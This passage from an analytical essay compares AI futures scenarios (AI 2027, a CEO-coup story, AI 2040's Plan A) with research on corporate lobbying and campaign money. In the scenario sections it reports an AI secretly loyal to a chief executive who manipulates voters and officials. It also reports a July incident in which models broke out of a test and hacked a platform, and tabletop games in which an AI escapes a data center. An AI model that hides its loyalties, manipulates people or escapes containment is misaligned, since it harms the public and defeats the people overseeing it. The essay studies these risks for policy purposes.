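| Replacement of other advisers | Access to the President and influence over jobs | Probably keeps the President from turning on him |

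The rest of the plot depends on the briefings, which require almost nothing of the chief executive. Executives already brief officials, and many argue that regulation helps China. In the scenario, that argument has to work for only a few weeks.

Without a superhuman AI on his side, though, by the end of 2027 he would have one vote on a committee, his rivals would still be in business or would have caught up with him, and he would need his candidate to win without help from the algorithms. He might still become a special adviser, which is a lot of influence for one businessman, but a President can dismiss an adviser at any time. Kastner doesn't explain why this President never dismisses him. The most likely reason is that the President also takes advice from Agent-5.

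The story covers the law only briefly. In AI 2027 the President has to buy off the rival chief executives. In this story they suspect a plot, but nobody goes to court. Like AI 2027, the story also leaves out campaign money. Including it would make the election easier to believe, because an ally could win with the chief executive's help even if Agent-5 were much worse at politics.

### A President's advantages and a company's

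The Forethought report treats company leaders and heads of state as different threats. Davidson explained on AXRP that coups usually take two forms. Soldiers can seize power, which almost never happens in established democracies, or an elected leader can remove the checks on his own power one at a time, as in Venezuela. Both have always needed many people to cooperate. In Ghana, for example, a military coup caused so much dissatisfaction that the country returned to more democratic rule. Davidson worries that sufficiently capable AI could replace the soldiers, officials and workers who might otherwise refuse to cooperate.

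A President already has authority and can act openly, giving a legitimate-sounding reason for each step. Davidson thinks current law might allow the government to program military robots simply to obey the commander in chief. But a President doesn't control the best models, and to get exclusive use of them he would have to intervene heavily in how a company develops them.

A chief executive has the best models by default but no authority over the army or the agencies. He therefore has to hide what he is doing, perhaps for years, since someone could later use a better method to test a stored copy of an old model and find the evidence. The military would also be a difficult target, because its equipment would probably run on hundreds of specialized systems and its security staff already look for Chinese tampering. Davidson saw arguments on both sides about which threat is more likely.

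The chief executive in Kastner's story lacks authority of his own, so he uses the President's. In an earlier version, there was a military coup. Kastner dropped it after deciding that an AI able to defeat the human military with robots could probably take power in a less heavy-handed way. The change makes the story more useful for judging companies' influence, because everything the chief executive gains after 2027 comes through a committee vote, a presidential order, an election or an appointment.

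Davidson thinks the current lack of rules helps both kinds of plotter. Very little constrains the labs. No explicit checks stop a President from demanding models without guardrails, and a few competing companies might struggle to refuse. He prefers several regulated companies to a single national project, though he thinks a carefully designed national project would be safer than the current situation. The merged project in Kastner's story is not carefully designed. It removes the competitors and leaves the government dependent on one company's AI.

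### Whether anyone would notice or stop it

One critic of the scenario doubted that such a large shift of power could stay hidden from the people losing it. The critic compared Agent-5's subtle slanting of social media with what TikTok could have done a few years ago, and didn't think TikTok could ever have put a much more pro-Chinese candidate in power. The critic thought subtle manipulation might multiply the odds of a chief executive becoming dictator by ten at most, for example from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred. Pushing harder, in the critic's view, would mean doing fairly blatant things and then discrediting everyone who complained.

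Kastner replied that social media and disinformation already shape many people's opinions, and that Agent-5 could tailor its nudges to each person. The chief executive also starts with money and prestige, and can take credit for Agent-5's benefits. Another commenter pointed out that Agent-5 is millions of copies acting together, so it might need only the skill of the best human politicians. The critic eventually conceded that Agent-5 would more likely than not succeed if it were wildly superhuman, as AI 2027 rates it by December 2027.

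The two sides mostly disagree about how much political skill can achieve, and no one has evidence about skill beyond that of the best humans. For an AI that is only as good as the best humans, the critic seems to have the better argument. A small advantage might decide one close election, but the chief executive would have to keep winning for years against other advisers, Congress and the military, who would wonder why they kept losing.

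Rival companies are another check. Kastner accepts that a group would find it harder to act alone if several companies were close in capability. Davidson thinks that even two separate labs would provide much of this protection. Each could use its AI to audit the other's for hidden loyalties, and the military could let one company's AI control a robot while the other's had the power to shut it down. Kastner's story includes such an audit, but only after OpenBrain's lead has made it useless. An audit would have a much better chance of working if the labs were a month or two apart.

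But the government can end that competition. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, includes a short story in which the leading company, Apex AI, has competitors only months behind it. The US government merges American AI development anyway because it fears China. Apex gets three of the nine seats on the new oversight council and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Later the President proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex and a partner 60 percent of the computing power used for American AI. The council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory if he goes ahead, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Apex's AI slants its advice, but by 2032 AI companies also pay most federal taxes, so officials would have good reason to hesitate even if the advice were honest.

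The chief executive might also back out for fear that the AI would betray him. Kastner points out that an AI that is loyal to him and one that is using him look the same from outside, so he would have to be unreasonably confident to go ahead. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that even a one in 20 chance of betrayal should deter someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson answered that a company willing to deploy a model widely has already accepted most of that risk, though he agreed that leaders who worry about misalignment will be more hesitant.

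Existing institutions might also stop the plot before it gets far. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Zershaaneh Qureshi asked Hadshar whether checks and balances wouldn't prevent this. Kastner thinks an appropriately concerned government should be able to stop insiders from making AIs loyal to them personally, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. The government could start by requiring companies to be open about what they are doing. Later it would need tamper-proof oversight of every employee, including chief executives. It might also require the AIs that companies use internally to follow the same rules as the ones they sell.

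These measures have to be working before AIs can hide their goals, and in the story the committee comes a few months too late. Officials who learn about AI from the chief executive's weekly briefings may not become concerned in time, and many may also agree with him about China. When a reader asked why the scenarios rule out cooperation, AI Futures Project replied that the people in charge will probably be more optimistic about a race, some because they don't expect AI to change the world so much and others because they think the United States can win. According to 80,000 Hours, more oversight could also make it easier for government officials to seize power, even as it makes a power grab by a company harder.

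## AI 2040 and official foresight: scenarios in which governments set the terms

In both of the AI Futures Project's 2025 stories, the President comes to rely on one company's AI. The group's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year story in which the US and Chinese governments instead decide how fast AI may improve, and companies in both countries work within that limit. In the story, this delays superintelligence, meaning AI that beats the best humans at everything while being faster and cheaper, from 2030 to 2040. The group calls its proposal Plan A and describes it as a recommendation, "not a prediction", though it thinks the plan is plausible enough to aim for.

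### How the deal works

AI dominates the 2028 presidential election in the story, and the winner is left open. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, described the candidates' options in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The United States could race (Plan D), slow down by a few months while staying ahead of China (Plan C), or slow down while also holding China back through export controls or sabotage (Plan B). It could also agree with China to shut AI development down (Plan S) or to slow it under inspection (Plan A). The new President chooses Plan A, and the deal starts in 2029.

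The two governments start by controlling AI chips, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes. Its writer, Scott Alexander, contributed some text to the scenario but isn't a co-author. Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, so the governments tell them to supply only licensed customers and send inspectors to check. Most of the chips already sold are in giant data centers that are hard to hide. The governments trace the rest through customer records and expect to find about 98.5 percent of all existing chips. These go to licensed data centers that the other country's auditors may visit.

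Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the other AI companies keep training and selling models in those data centers, under a limit on capability that both governments raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s the governments hold the limit at about the level of top human experts until researchers can reliably control smarter models.

The labs must also publish nearly everything that happens in the data centers where they train models, including their methods, but conversations with customers stay private. If the deal collapses, each government can use built-in kill switches to destroy the other's new data centers. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia and China would build its in Canada, where the other country could easily seize them.

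### What the labs give up

The deal leaves the labs in business but takes away much of what makes a leading lab valuable.

| Term | What a leading lab loses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed chips | Freedom to buy chips and put them where it likes | A supply of chips for approved sites |
| Published research | Trade secrets, and with them much of its lead | Its customers' private data |
| Ceiling on capability | The chance to reach superintelligence first | A growing market for models below the ceiling |
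| Kill switches | Secure ownership of new data centers | The computing power it had before the deal |

The inspection equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data center, a much smaller burden than losing a lead in AI. Under the deal, governments limit the growth of computing power with tradable permits and spend the proceeds on a citizens' dividend. Payments start at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reach $1.6 million by 2035, after adjusting for falling prices.

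Any compensation for the labs would come from a share in a booming economy. Alexander argues that powerful AI would create a surplus big enough to satisfy everyone, but the labs might get little of it. Kokotajlo expects AI under the deal to become a commodity, with many equivalent products competing as packaged foods do. Commodity producers often make thin profits even when their customers benefit enormously. A lab that leads in 2029 would be giving up a chance at dominance for a place in a crowded market, and its shareholders would probably see this immediately.

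One commenter in the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* thought that announcing the plan's pause would cause a stock market crash 30 to 50 percent as large as if governments destroyed the whole AI chip industry. The commenter considered the crash and the "industry outcry" one of the main political barriers to the plan. A reply pointed out that investors would see a good chance of the pause ending soon, which would make the crash smaller. Even a smaller crash would put pressure on the President, since fear of a crash gives companies structural power.

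### What lets the President overrule them

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July 2026, Kokotajlo said that the companies were "probably not going to like it" and that it would be unrealistic to expect them to publish their research voluntarily, but that the US and Chinese governments could make them. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, replied that big companies often stop good policies, and asked how likely it was that the American labs wouldn't block this one. Kokotajlo gave the authors' odds for something like Plan A happening at all, which he remembered as roughly 5 to 20 percent.

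That number doesn't measure how much he fears the companies, because it also covers Chinese refusal and a President who isn't interested. On Lawfare, his interviewer noted that he had recently raised his estimate from 15 to 18 percent. He raised it because OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He had also lowered his estimate of the chance of no slowdown at all from 30 to 20 percent.

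Incidents like this one are the most convincing source of presidential power in the group's tabletop exercises. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that leaders in the games often let things get out of hand and then completely reverse course, for example after an AI escapes from a data center. The reversal usually comes too late, but in three or four of the last hundred or so games, an escaped AI frightened countries into shutting down most data centers and planning a slow, open restart much like Plan A.

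A frightened President would still need legal authority. Alexander says the deal merely tightens existing rules similar to its chip licensing. That is true of sales abroad, but requiring an American lab to get a license to buy American chips for a site in Texas would be a new kind of rule.

Of Plan A's terms, the ceiling on capability most resembles what the government has already done, in the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic. But that restriction lasted less than three weeks, and Plan A has to last more than a decade. Other terms require companies to publish their methods, admit Chinese inspectors, and build in Mongolia. The Defense Production Act is a poor fit for any of these requirements, so the President would almost certainly need Congress to authorize them. The companies would probably also sue, arguing that forced publication takes their property without payment.

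### The step that critics say is missing

Dave Friedman's newsletter post *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't simply assume the political change that the policy depends on. Private companies own the labs and the data centers. Congress controls legislation and spending, courts hear property claims, states influence energy and construction, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. "An election mandate is not an administrative apparatus," he writes. In his view, the scenario assumes that the United States can command industry as China does and that China can be as open to auditors as the United States is, though neither country has shown the capacity it would need.

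Friedman is most persuasive about the terms that require companies to act. He is less persuasive about chips, because the government would mainly have to control a few suppliers, and he accepts that advanced chip production is easier to observe than ordinary software development.

A reader who commented on the group's announcement thought the scenario instead understated what the government would do. If voters dislike AI companies and candidates compete to sound toughest, the reader argued, one of them will promise to take the companies over, and no milder proposal could compete. The reader also doubted that the labs could stay privately owned under a deal with China. The comment cites the Defense Production Act as legal authority for a takeover, but the Act no longer allows one, so this President would need Congress too. Friedman expects the government to manage less than the scenario shows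 and the reader expects it to do more, but both doubt that privately owned labs would simply carry on under the ceiling.

*Additional research for Plan A*, a post published the day after the scenario, describes US domestic governance as a part the team is "especially uncertain" about and largely outside its expertise. When a reader asked how the necessary change in government would come about, a co-author replied that the plan needs the government to decide to change the status quo, "so probably won't happen". The co-author expected the political will to grow as AI affected more of life, though possibly too late.

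In the scenario, the United States does little at home before the deal with China beyond passing a modest transparency law in 2027. Kokotajlo now wishes it had regulated its own companies first and then asked China to match it, because China would take the United States more seriously if it had already accepted costs. Regulating first would also protect against faster progress, since his median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, before the deal begins. One rule he suggests would make labs use, say, 80 percent of their computing power for customers and only 20 percent for research.

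Regulating first is probably better policy, but it makes the companies' influence harder to avoid. If a lab warns that regulation will hand China the lead, the President has no Chinese promise to point to. Officials in AI 2027 never find an answer to the same warning. Kokotajlo thinks voters want rules whatever China does. He is also encouraged by a July letter in which more than 1,000 lab employees asked for government-backed ways to slow down, which OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed.

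### Whether open research would weaken the companies' influence

Compulsory publication is the scenario's most original answer to company influence, because it would make officials less dependent on companies for information. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a government regulator consists of a few people who may lack expertise and might be "bought or captured to some extent". If everything is public, academics, nonprofits and rival labs can look for problems too, and officials can read their arguments instead of relying on the company's account. Publication would also expose officials who punished a lab they disliked for something they let a favored lab do.

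His co-authors thought more ordinary auditing would probably be enough. He disagreed because he doesn't trust the auditors, but he thinks this is probably the least likely of Plan A's terms to happen. Friedman adds that outside evaluators can reduce how much an agency needs to know but can't give it the authority to act on what it learns.

In the scenario's example of how this would work, set in 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results on AI that keeps learning after its release. Experts around the world notice at once and argue in public. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators see no problem, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until both countries ban it. The company takes no part in the argument, though it would have had good reason to lobby the Chinese government. The blog post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes the passage to argue that the deal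 has detailed rules for companies but no procedure for settling disputes between governments. Kokotajlo's team replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, and that muddling through with open research would still be a big improvement.

The commenter who predicted the crash wrote a rival version, in which an Indian lab publishes a vague paper about a technique that makes its model subtly smarter. The American agency responsible has 200 staff, some of whom joined because they worry about ocean data centers harming fish. By the time the matter reaches the Indian regulator, two American companies have probably copied the technique. The President is busy with a war and a conference, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over a slightly better chatbot. The commenter concluded that such a system could at most halve the speed of progress, and that the companies most willing to bend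 the rules would come out ahead. This version is also fiction, and unflattering, but its companies act in their own interest. It suggests that governments would do better to control chips and factories, which they can count, than research methods, which they have to interpret.

### Scenarios written for officials

Planning exercises for policymakers usually present several futures without favoring one. In July 2025, the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations published *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, which describes five. The think tank charts them by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is, and warns that neither measure is precise.

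The concentration of AI development is a poor guide to who controls whom. A monopoly counts as highly concentrated whether it belongs to a government laboratory, where officials run the technology, or to a private company, whose owner they may depend on. Having several companies may give little protection against a monopoly if one government has power over all of them, which is why Kokotajlo calls a group of labs in a single country "a monopoly waiting to happen".

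In the slowest of the five futures, *The Plateau*, investors limit the companies more than officials do. Models still make basic reasoning errors in 2026, businesses find that using them takes a lot of customization and staff training, and private funding for ever larger training facilities dries up. A lab in that position would have little structural power because its troubles would barely affect the wider economy, though it might lobby harder for public contracts. Actual progress and revenue have since exceeded those in this scenario.

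The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the Government Office for Science in June 2026, also has five futures. The uncertainties behind them include how concentrated frontier development will be "across companies and nations", how long any advantage will last, and how expensive and accessible AI will be. It may not matter much to Britain whether an American company or the American government has more power over AI, because Britain can control neither. In AI 2027, the British testing institute loses access to the best models, and the White House does nothing to restore it.

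Exercises like these need to leave officials' decisions open, including how to respond to a dominant company, so that officials can practice making them. But this makes concentration look like a condition that officials have to cope with, when it partly depends on what they do. In AI 2027, the President raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power by closing its rivals' projects. In AI 2040, governments help smaller companies catch up by making the leading companies publish. Any company with a stake in those decisions would try to influence them.

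### How a scenario's purpose shapes its government

A scenario written to recommend a policy has to include a government that can carry it out. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". This isn't dishonest, because readers can't judge what a policy would lead to unless someone in the story adopts it. In a scenario written as a warning, the government has to fail to prevent the harm. Kastner's story is about a chief executive who ends up ruling through the President, and the plot works only if the oversight committee arrives after the AIs have become secretly loyal. AI 2027 was a forecast, so its President should have been based on evidence, but there was little evidence about how Presidents would act. The same group wrote a President who gives way to a lab and, a year later, one who gives orders to all the labs. The difference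 comes mostly from the purpose of each story, and is very little evidence of whether Washington had grown stronger in between.

The purpose of AI 2040 explains why its President is determined, but not why the labs comply. Kokotajlo says everything in the scenario is a prediction except the main recommendations, which would make the labs' behavior a prediction and therefore open to challenge. In Alexander's version of the rule, America makes only good choices and "all non-Americans behave naturally", including by trying to thwart it. That makes the labs' own country the cooperative side, and AI 2040 devotes far more effort to how China might cheat than to how OpenAI might.

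The group's exercises have the same gap. Games that start from the conditions of AI 2027 usually produce a power struggle between the President and the American labs. Games of Plan A go much better on average, but they start after the United States and China have informally agreed to something like it, when the hardest domestic argument is already over. Some still fail. In roughly two, the countries limited computing power without opening up research and learned little about alignment, and then a new administration loosened the limits. In another, the AIs were safe but the US President became a dictator, so a government strong enough to overrule the labs brings its own danger.

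Kokotajlo wants policymakers to rehearse their AI plans as armies rehearse battles. He cites a war game the Japanese navy held before Midway. The officer playing the Americans had a fleet waiting to the north and wrecked the Japanese force, but the planners dismissed the result because they believed the Americans didn't know they were coming. A comparable test of Plan A would start before the agreement with China and have one player defend the labs' trade secrets with lawyers, campaign money and allies in Congress.

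## What research has found about company influence on policy

In writing its scenarios, the AI Futures Project had to guess how officials treat a company that wants something from them. Political scientists have studied this question in other industries for decades, and a few researchers have now studied it for AI. The AI research mainly describes how companies try to influence policy, while the older research on lobbying measures some of the effects, mostly in Congress. The most useful finding from the lobbying research for a scenario writer is that defending an existing policy is much easier than changing one.

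### What experts said in early 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They looked for candidates at relevant government and civil society institutions, on published lists of AI policy experts, and through Google searches and referrals. They wanted a mix of backgrounds and political views, but they approached nobody then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI. Two interviews were with congressional staffers, one current and one former. The rest were mostly with academics and staff at think tanks and advocacy groups, four of them British or European.

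The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways that companies influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI. Experts named agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10 and information management in 9. They named media capture and cultural capture through status in 7 interviews each.

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems officials think about and which solutions they consider. For example, companies tell policymakers that regulation would make the US lose the race with China, or publish their own safety policies, which then become the starting point for official rules. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military using the military's own statistics. An AI ethics researcher thought the attention given to text and image generators had helped companies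 avoid questions about police and military uses of AI.

Advocacy is lobbying in the broad sense. Academic capture works through researchers, who may depend on companies for money or computing power and later advise officials. Information management is how companies exploit information dependence. One interviewee pointed out that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Capture through status happens when politicians adopt executives' views because they admire the executives or want to be seen with them. Media capture includes sponsored articles and events that companies host jointly with news organizations.

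Only four experts thought donations and gifts were already an important way to influence AI policy, though a fifth expert expected them to become one. The interviews took place before AI companies and investors began spending heavily on the 2026 elections, so this result is probably out of date.

Most of the experts who worried about capture feared it would lead to weak rules or none. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies and rules that apply to the businesses using a model but not to the lab that made it. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, the kind of capture Stigler described. One of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered in an industry where a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured.

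These numbers show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how often companies use it or how often it works. Agenda-setting may have come first because it is the most powerful channel, or because people who work in policy see it happening in their daily debates. The experts also answered from a prepared list, although they could add to it. Nobody in the sample worked for a leading lab, and none of the interviewees whom Wei and colleagues identify as government staff worked in the executive branch. The study also left out influence that benefits the public, so it can't show how often companies' advice made a policy better.

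### What 100 news articles show

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is based on published reporting instead of interviews. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news about AI regulation. The team used those discussions and research on industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals to list 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, avoidance of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate.

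The team then applied the list to two sets of articles. The smaller set was a random sample of 25 from 100 articles that researchers had shared in a private forum. For the larger set, the team searched Google News for coverage of AI policy in the United States, the European Union and Britain around four events between late 2023 and early 2025: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. From the 24,629 results, they kept only Reuters articles with a relevant word in the title, such as "openai" or "antitrust". They chose Reuters because an analysis of news sites had rated it the most reliable. This left 683 articles, from which they picked 181 by reading the titles, then sampled 75 of those.

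Two people coded each article separately. They picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, at least one of the same mechanisms for another 44, and none of the same mechanisms for the other 35. Each pair then discussed its differences and dropped any mechanism it couldn't agree on. One coder had counted a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defense startup as economic coercion of the German government. The team removed it after deciding that only explicit threats should count as coercion. This was a sensible way to settle disagreements, but another group using the same list might well have reached different totals.

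The articles contained 249 instances of the 27 mechanisms. The two most common categories were influence over knowledge and public debate, and avoidance of the law. Seventeen percent of the articles described companies disregarding existing laws, and 14 percent described companies stretching their meaning. About half of the articles also contained an argument that justified the companies' behavior. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 percent), followed by complaints about red tape (15 percent) and appeals to the national interest, including the AI race.

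The 249 cases do not all show a company changing policy. A company that breaks a privacy law changes what the government does only if officials respond by not enforcing the law. One of the mechanisms, "government adopting industry framing", applies when officials repeat the industry's arguments, but some of those officials may have believed the arguments anyway. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture there is or identify what causes it.

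Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles that researchers had shared with each other, but in only 3 percent of the Reuters articles. For the revolving door, the figures were 24 and 5 percent. The gap in lobbying coverage is too large to reflect a real difference in how active lobbyists were. Researchers who worry about capture share stories about lobbying, while Reuters reporters covering a summit write about speeches, announcements and lawsuits. News coverage, like a list of lawsuits, over-represents open conflict.

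Both studies found that companies' influence over the terms of the debate was the most visible kind. Their agreement is weaker support for the finding than it seems, because Birhane and colleagues drew on the earlier interview study when they reviewed past research, and both methods are more likely to detect channels that outsiders can see.

### What a lobbyist's connections are worth

*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) examines how the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator changed when that senator left office. The lobbyist loses a personal connection to someone in power but still knows just as much about Congress and the policy area, so the change in revenue helps separate the value of connections from the value of knowledge.

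Lobbyists' revenue fell by 24 percent on average when the senators they had worked for left office. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger for lobbyists who had worked for more senior senators. Revenue also fell in the small number of cases where a senator left unexpectedly, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), which described an early version of the paper. This makes it unlikely that clients had simply planned to leave at the same time as the senator. In a 2010 column about that early version, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues estimated the loss at about $177,000 a year per lobbyist.

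Economists calculated that people who had worked in the federal government brought in 56 percent of private lobbying firms' revenue, according to Conversable Economist's *Why Lobbyists Get Paid* (2012).

The study measures how much clients are willing to pay for a connection, and they may be paying for meetings that achieve very little. About three-quarters of the revenue remained after the senator left, so clients must also value other things, such as expertise or the lobbyist's other contacts. A lab that hires a senior senator's former aide is therefore buying something with a market price, but part of its value disappears when the senator retires.

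The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether the revolving door already mattered in AI. One predicted that industry would be eager to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. The economists' study suggests that this person would be worth the most while their former boss was still in office. The study did not cover people who move from industry to advising a President while keeping their investments.

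### What donors get

Donors usually give to politicians who already agree with them, which makes the effect of campaign money hard to study. If a senator who received money from AI investors votes against an AI rule, the money may have changed the vote, or the investors may have chosen a senator who was going to vote that way. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided this problem with an experiment.

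In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 members of the House of Representatives to meet with about a dozen local people about a bill to ban a chemical. The members were all from one party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill. Everyone seeking a meeting had given money to political campaigns. Researchers randomly chose 64 offices to receive an email describing the group as "local campaign donors", while the other 127 received one describing them as "local constituents". The emails were otherwise essentially the same, and neither said that anyone had given money to the member receiving it.

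| Most senior person who agreed to meet | Offices told they were constituents | Offices told they were donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Offices were only slightly more likely to offer donors some kind of meeting, but the meetings they offered donors were with much more senior people. The numbers behind the percentages are small. A chief of staff or member of Congress met with constituents in 3 of 127 offices, and with donors in 8 of 64. If being a donor made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The result for members of Congress alone is less certain.

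Kalla and Broockman's experiment probably understates the access major donors get, because the only difference between its groups was a few words in an email to a scheduler. Large donors often hand over checks in person and get to know the politician. Kalla and Broockman also suggest that a legislator might meet a donor to stop him from funding an opponent. A super PAC can make that threat with far larger sums.

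However, the experiment measured access and provides little evidence about policy. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the experiment, the same share of each group, and the House never voted on it. Other research on whether donations change votes has produced very mixed results. Kalla and Broockman cite a survey which found that more than three-quarters of the research on campaign money was inconclusive or found an effect in the opposite direction. The safest conclusion is that money helps a company get its case heard by someone important, but nobody has shown how often that changes the decision.

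### How often policy changes at all

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) is the largest study of whether lobbying works. Most research on lobbying looks at famous cases or at bills that reach a vote, but most proposals in Washington never do. The team wanted its sample to include forgotten proposals too.

The researchers sampled organizations from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active ones the highest chance of being chosen. They asked a lobbyist at each organization to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on, which produced a list of 98 issues, from President Clinton's China trade bill to Medicaid payments for social workers. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, mapped who was on each side, and followed each issue for about four years.

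Policy changed on 41 percent of the issues and stayed the same on the rest. Whether a group was defending the existing policy was one of the best single predictors of its success, and a better one than how much money it had. Resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts, according to the publisher's summary at Chicago Reference.

Money predicts so little partly because the sides are usually mixed. Companies, unions, citizen groups and government officials often work together, so both sides tend to include rich and poor groups. About 40 percent of the advocates the team identified were government officials. In the late 1990s, for example, banks tried to stop credit unions from taking on more kinds of members. The banks mostly lost, although they had far more money and had contacts in every congressional district. The credit unions had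 a friendly public image and a federal regulator whose job was to keep them healthy.

Even a proposal with no organized opponents can fail. In 1999 nearly 100 groups, including large telephone companies, tried to abolish a 3 percent tax on phone bills, which Congress had created to help pay for the Spanish-American War. They had money, well-connected lobbyists and public support. The House passed the bill with only two votes against it, but Senate leaders had other priorities and postponed it. Supporters tried to add it to a larger bill, but the President vetoed that bill. By the next Congress the budget surplus had disappeared, and the bill no longer had a chance of passing.

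In an earlier paper from the same project, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006) also found that supporters of the status quo engage in far fewer activities than challengers do. This makes it hard to detect when a company blocks a new policy. To stop a law, an AI lab may only need to raise a few doubts and wait, without the campaign it would need to get one passed.

### Later work on who wins

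Later research has qualified the finding that money hardly matters. The original team re-examined the 98 issues, and Marie Hojnacki and three co-authors described the results in Good Authority, a political science publication. Business groups and citizen groups succeeded equally often when they opposed each other. When business faced no opposition, it often succeeded, as when it sought money for Army helicopters, while citizen groups without opponents were more often ignored. Businesses also have the resources to pursue many goals at once, so they can lose most of the big public fights and still win many small, less visible ones.

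The same article shows how much a change of President can matter. Business groups were less successful than citizen groups under Clinton but equally successful under George W. Bush, whose administration relaxed rules on mine waste and overturned standards meant to reduce workplace injuries.

The involvement of a few very powerful groups may also matter more than the total amount of money on each side. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) uses this idea to reconcile Baumgartner's results with the work of the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that the positions of major interest groups do affect which policies the government adopts. Spending tends to cancel out across all the groups on an issue, but the preferences of the few at the top do not. Leading AI companies may now be among those few. If so, the 5 percent figure would understate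 their influence, because it is an average over all kinds of groups.

Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) draws on histories of how policies came about, in which historians credit interest groups with change nearly as often as they credit legislators and officials. It also reports high success rates for technology industries and low ones for unions. Because historians write about policies that changed, these histories have the opposite bias to the random sample. They can show who helps to bring about a change, but not how often attempts succeed.

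A study of active issues also misses influence over which issues become active. A Cato Institute review of *Lobbying and Policy Change* notes that money secures a place in policy debates even if it doesn't bring victory, and that the concerns of the poor are largely absent from Congress's agenda. Counting wins and losses therefore leaves out disputes that no one could afford to start.

The data are now more than 20 years old. The original team has begun to revisit the same issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* (Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues) to see whether the winners are still winning. None of the 98 issues involved a company as valuable as today's leading labs. But Congress still has the features that protect the status quo, such as its two chambers and the Senate filibuster.

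### Worked example: blocking a rule or winning a privilege

Suppose a scenario includes two pending bills that affect the fictional lab Halden. One would make labs give each new model to federal testers 90 days before releasing it. The other would protect labs from lawsuits when customers use their models to cause harm. Halden wants the testing bill to fail and the lawsuit bill to pass, and the writer has to decide what happens to each.

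As a starting point, if both bills are typical of the 98 issues, there is a 59 percent chance that policy on testing doesn't change over the next four years, and at most a 41 percent chance that Halden gets its protection from lawsuits. The 41 percent is a maximum because it includes changes that fall well short of what the proposer wanted. If, for illustration, half of all changes gave the proposer roughly what it asked for, Halden would get its protection about 20 percent of the time. It would escape the 90-day rule, or face a much weaker version, about 80 percent of the time.

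If change were equally likely in each of the four years, the chance of any change in a given year would be about 12 percent. A scenario in which Congress grants a lab a major privilege within a few months therefore needs a special reason, such as a crisis or the election of a new President.

The writer can then adjust the odds for the details. Doubling Halden's lobbying budget should barely change them. Having a federal agency on its side would probably help much more, as it did for the credit unions. Victims' groups, state governments and trial lawyers would probably oppose the lawsuit bill, and businesses have no particular advantage when they face opposition. Halden would have a better chance with something narrow that nobody else cares about, such as a line in a spending bill that pays for an agency to use its models.

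A company can be more likely to win without having more influence, though. The testing bill would probably have failed even without Halden's lobbying, so the story needs a moment when the bill was going to pass and Halden changed that. Winning on the lawsuit bill would be much rarer and much stronger evidence that Halden had power.

A company's odds also depend on what happens if Congress does nothing. Congress would have to pass a law to override state AI laws, so the odds of getting one are closer to those of winning a privilege than to those of blocking regulation. The Defense Production Act has an expiry date, so a company that wanted to weaken the President's powers under it would only need Congress not to renew it. If the 90-day rule became law, Halden would have to get the law changed instead of just keeping it from passing.

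### Presidential decisions taken in secret

Most of the decisive moments in AI 2027 are of a kind the research data doesn't cover. When the President decides against nationalizing OpenBrain, there is no bill, and the public doesn't know that nationalization was being considered.

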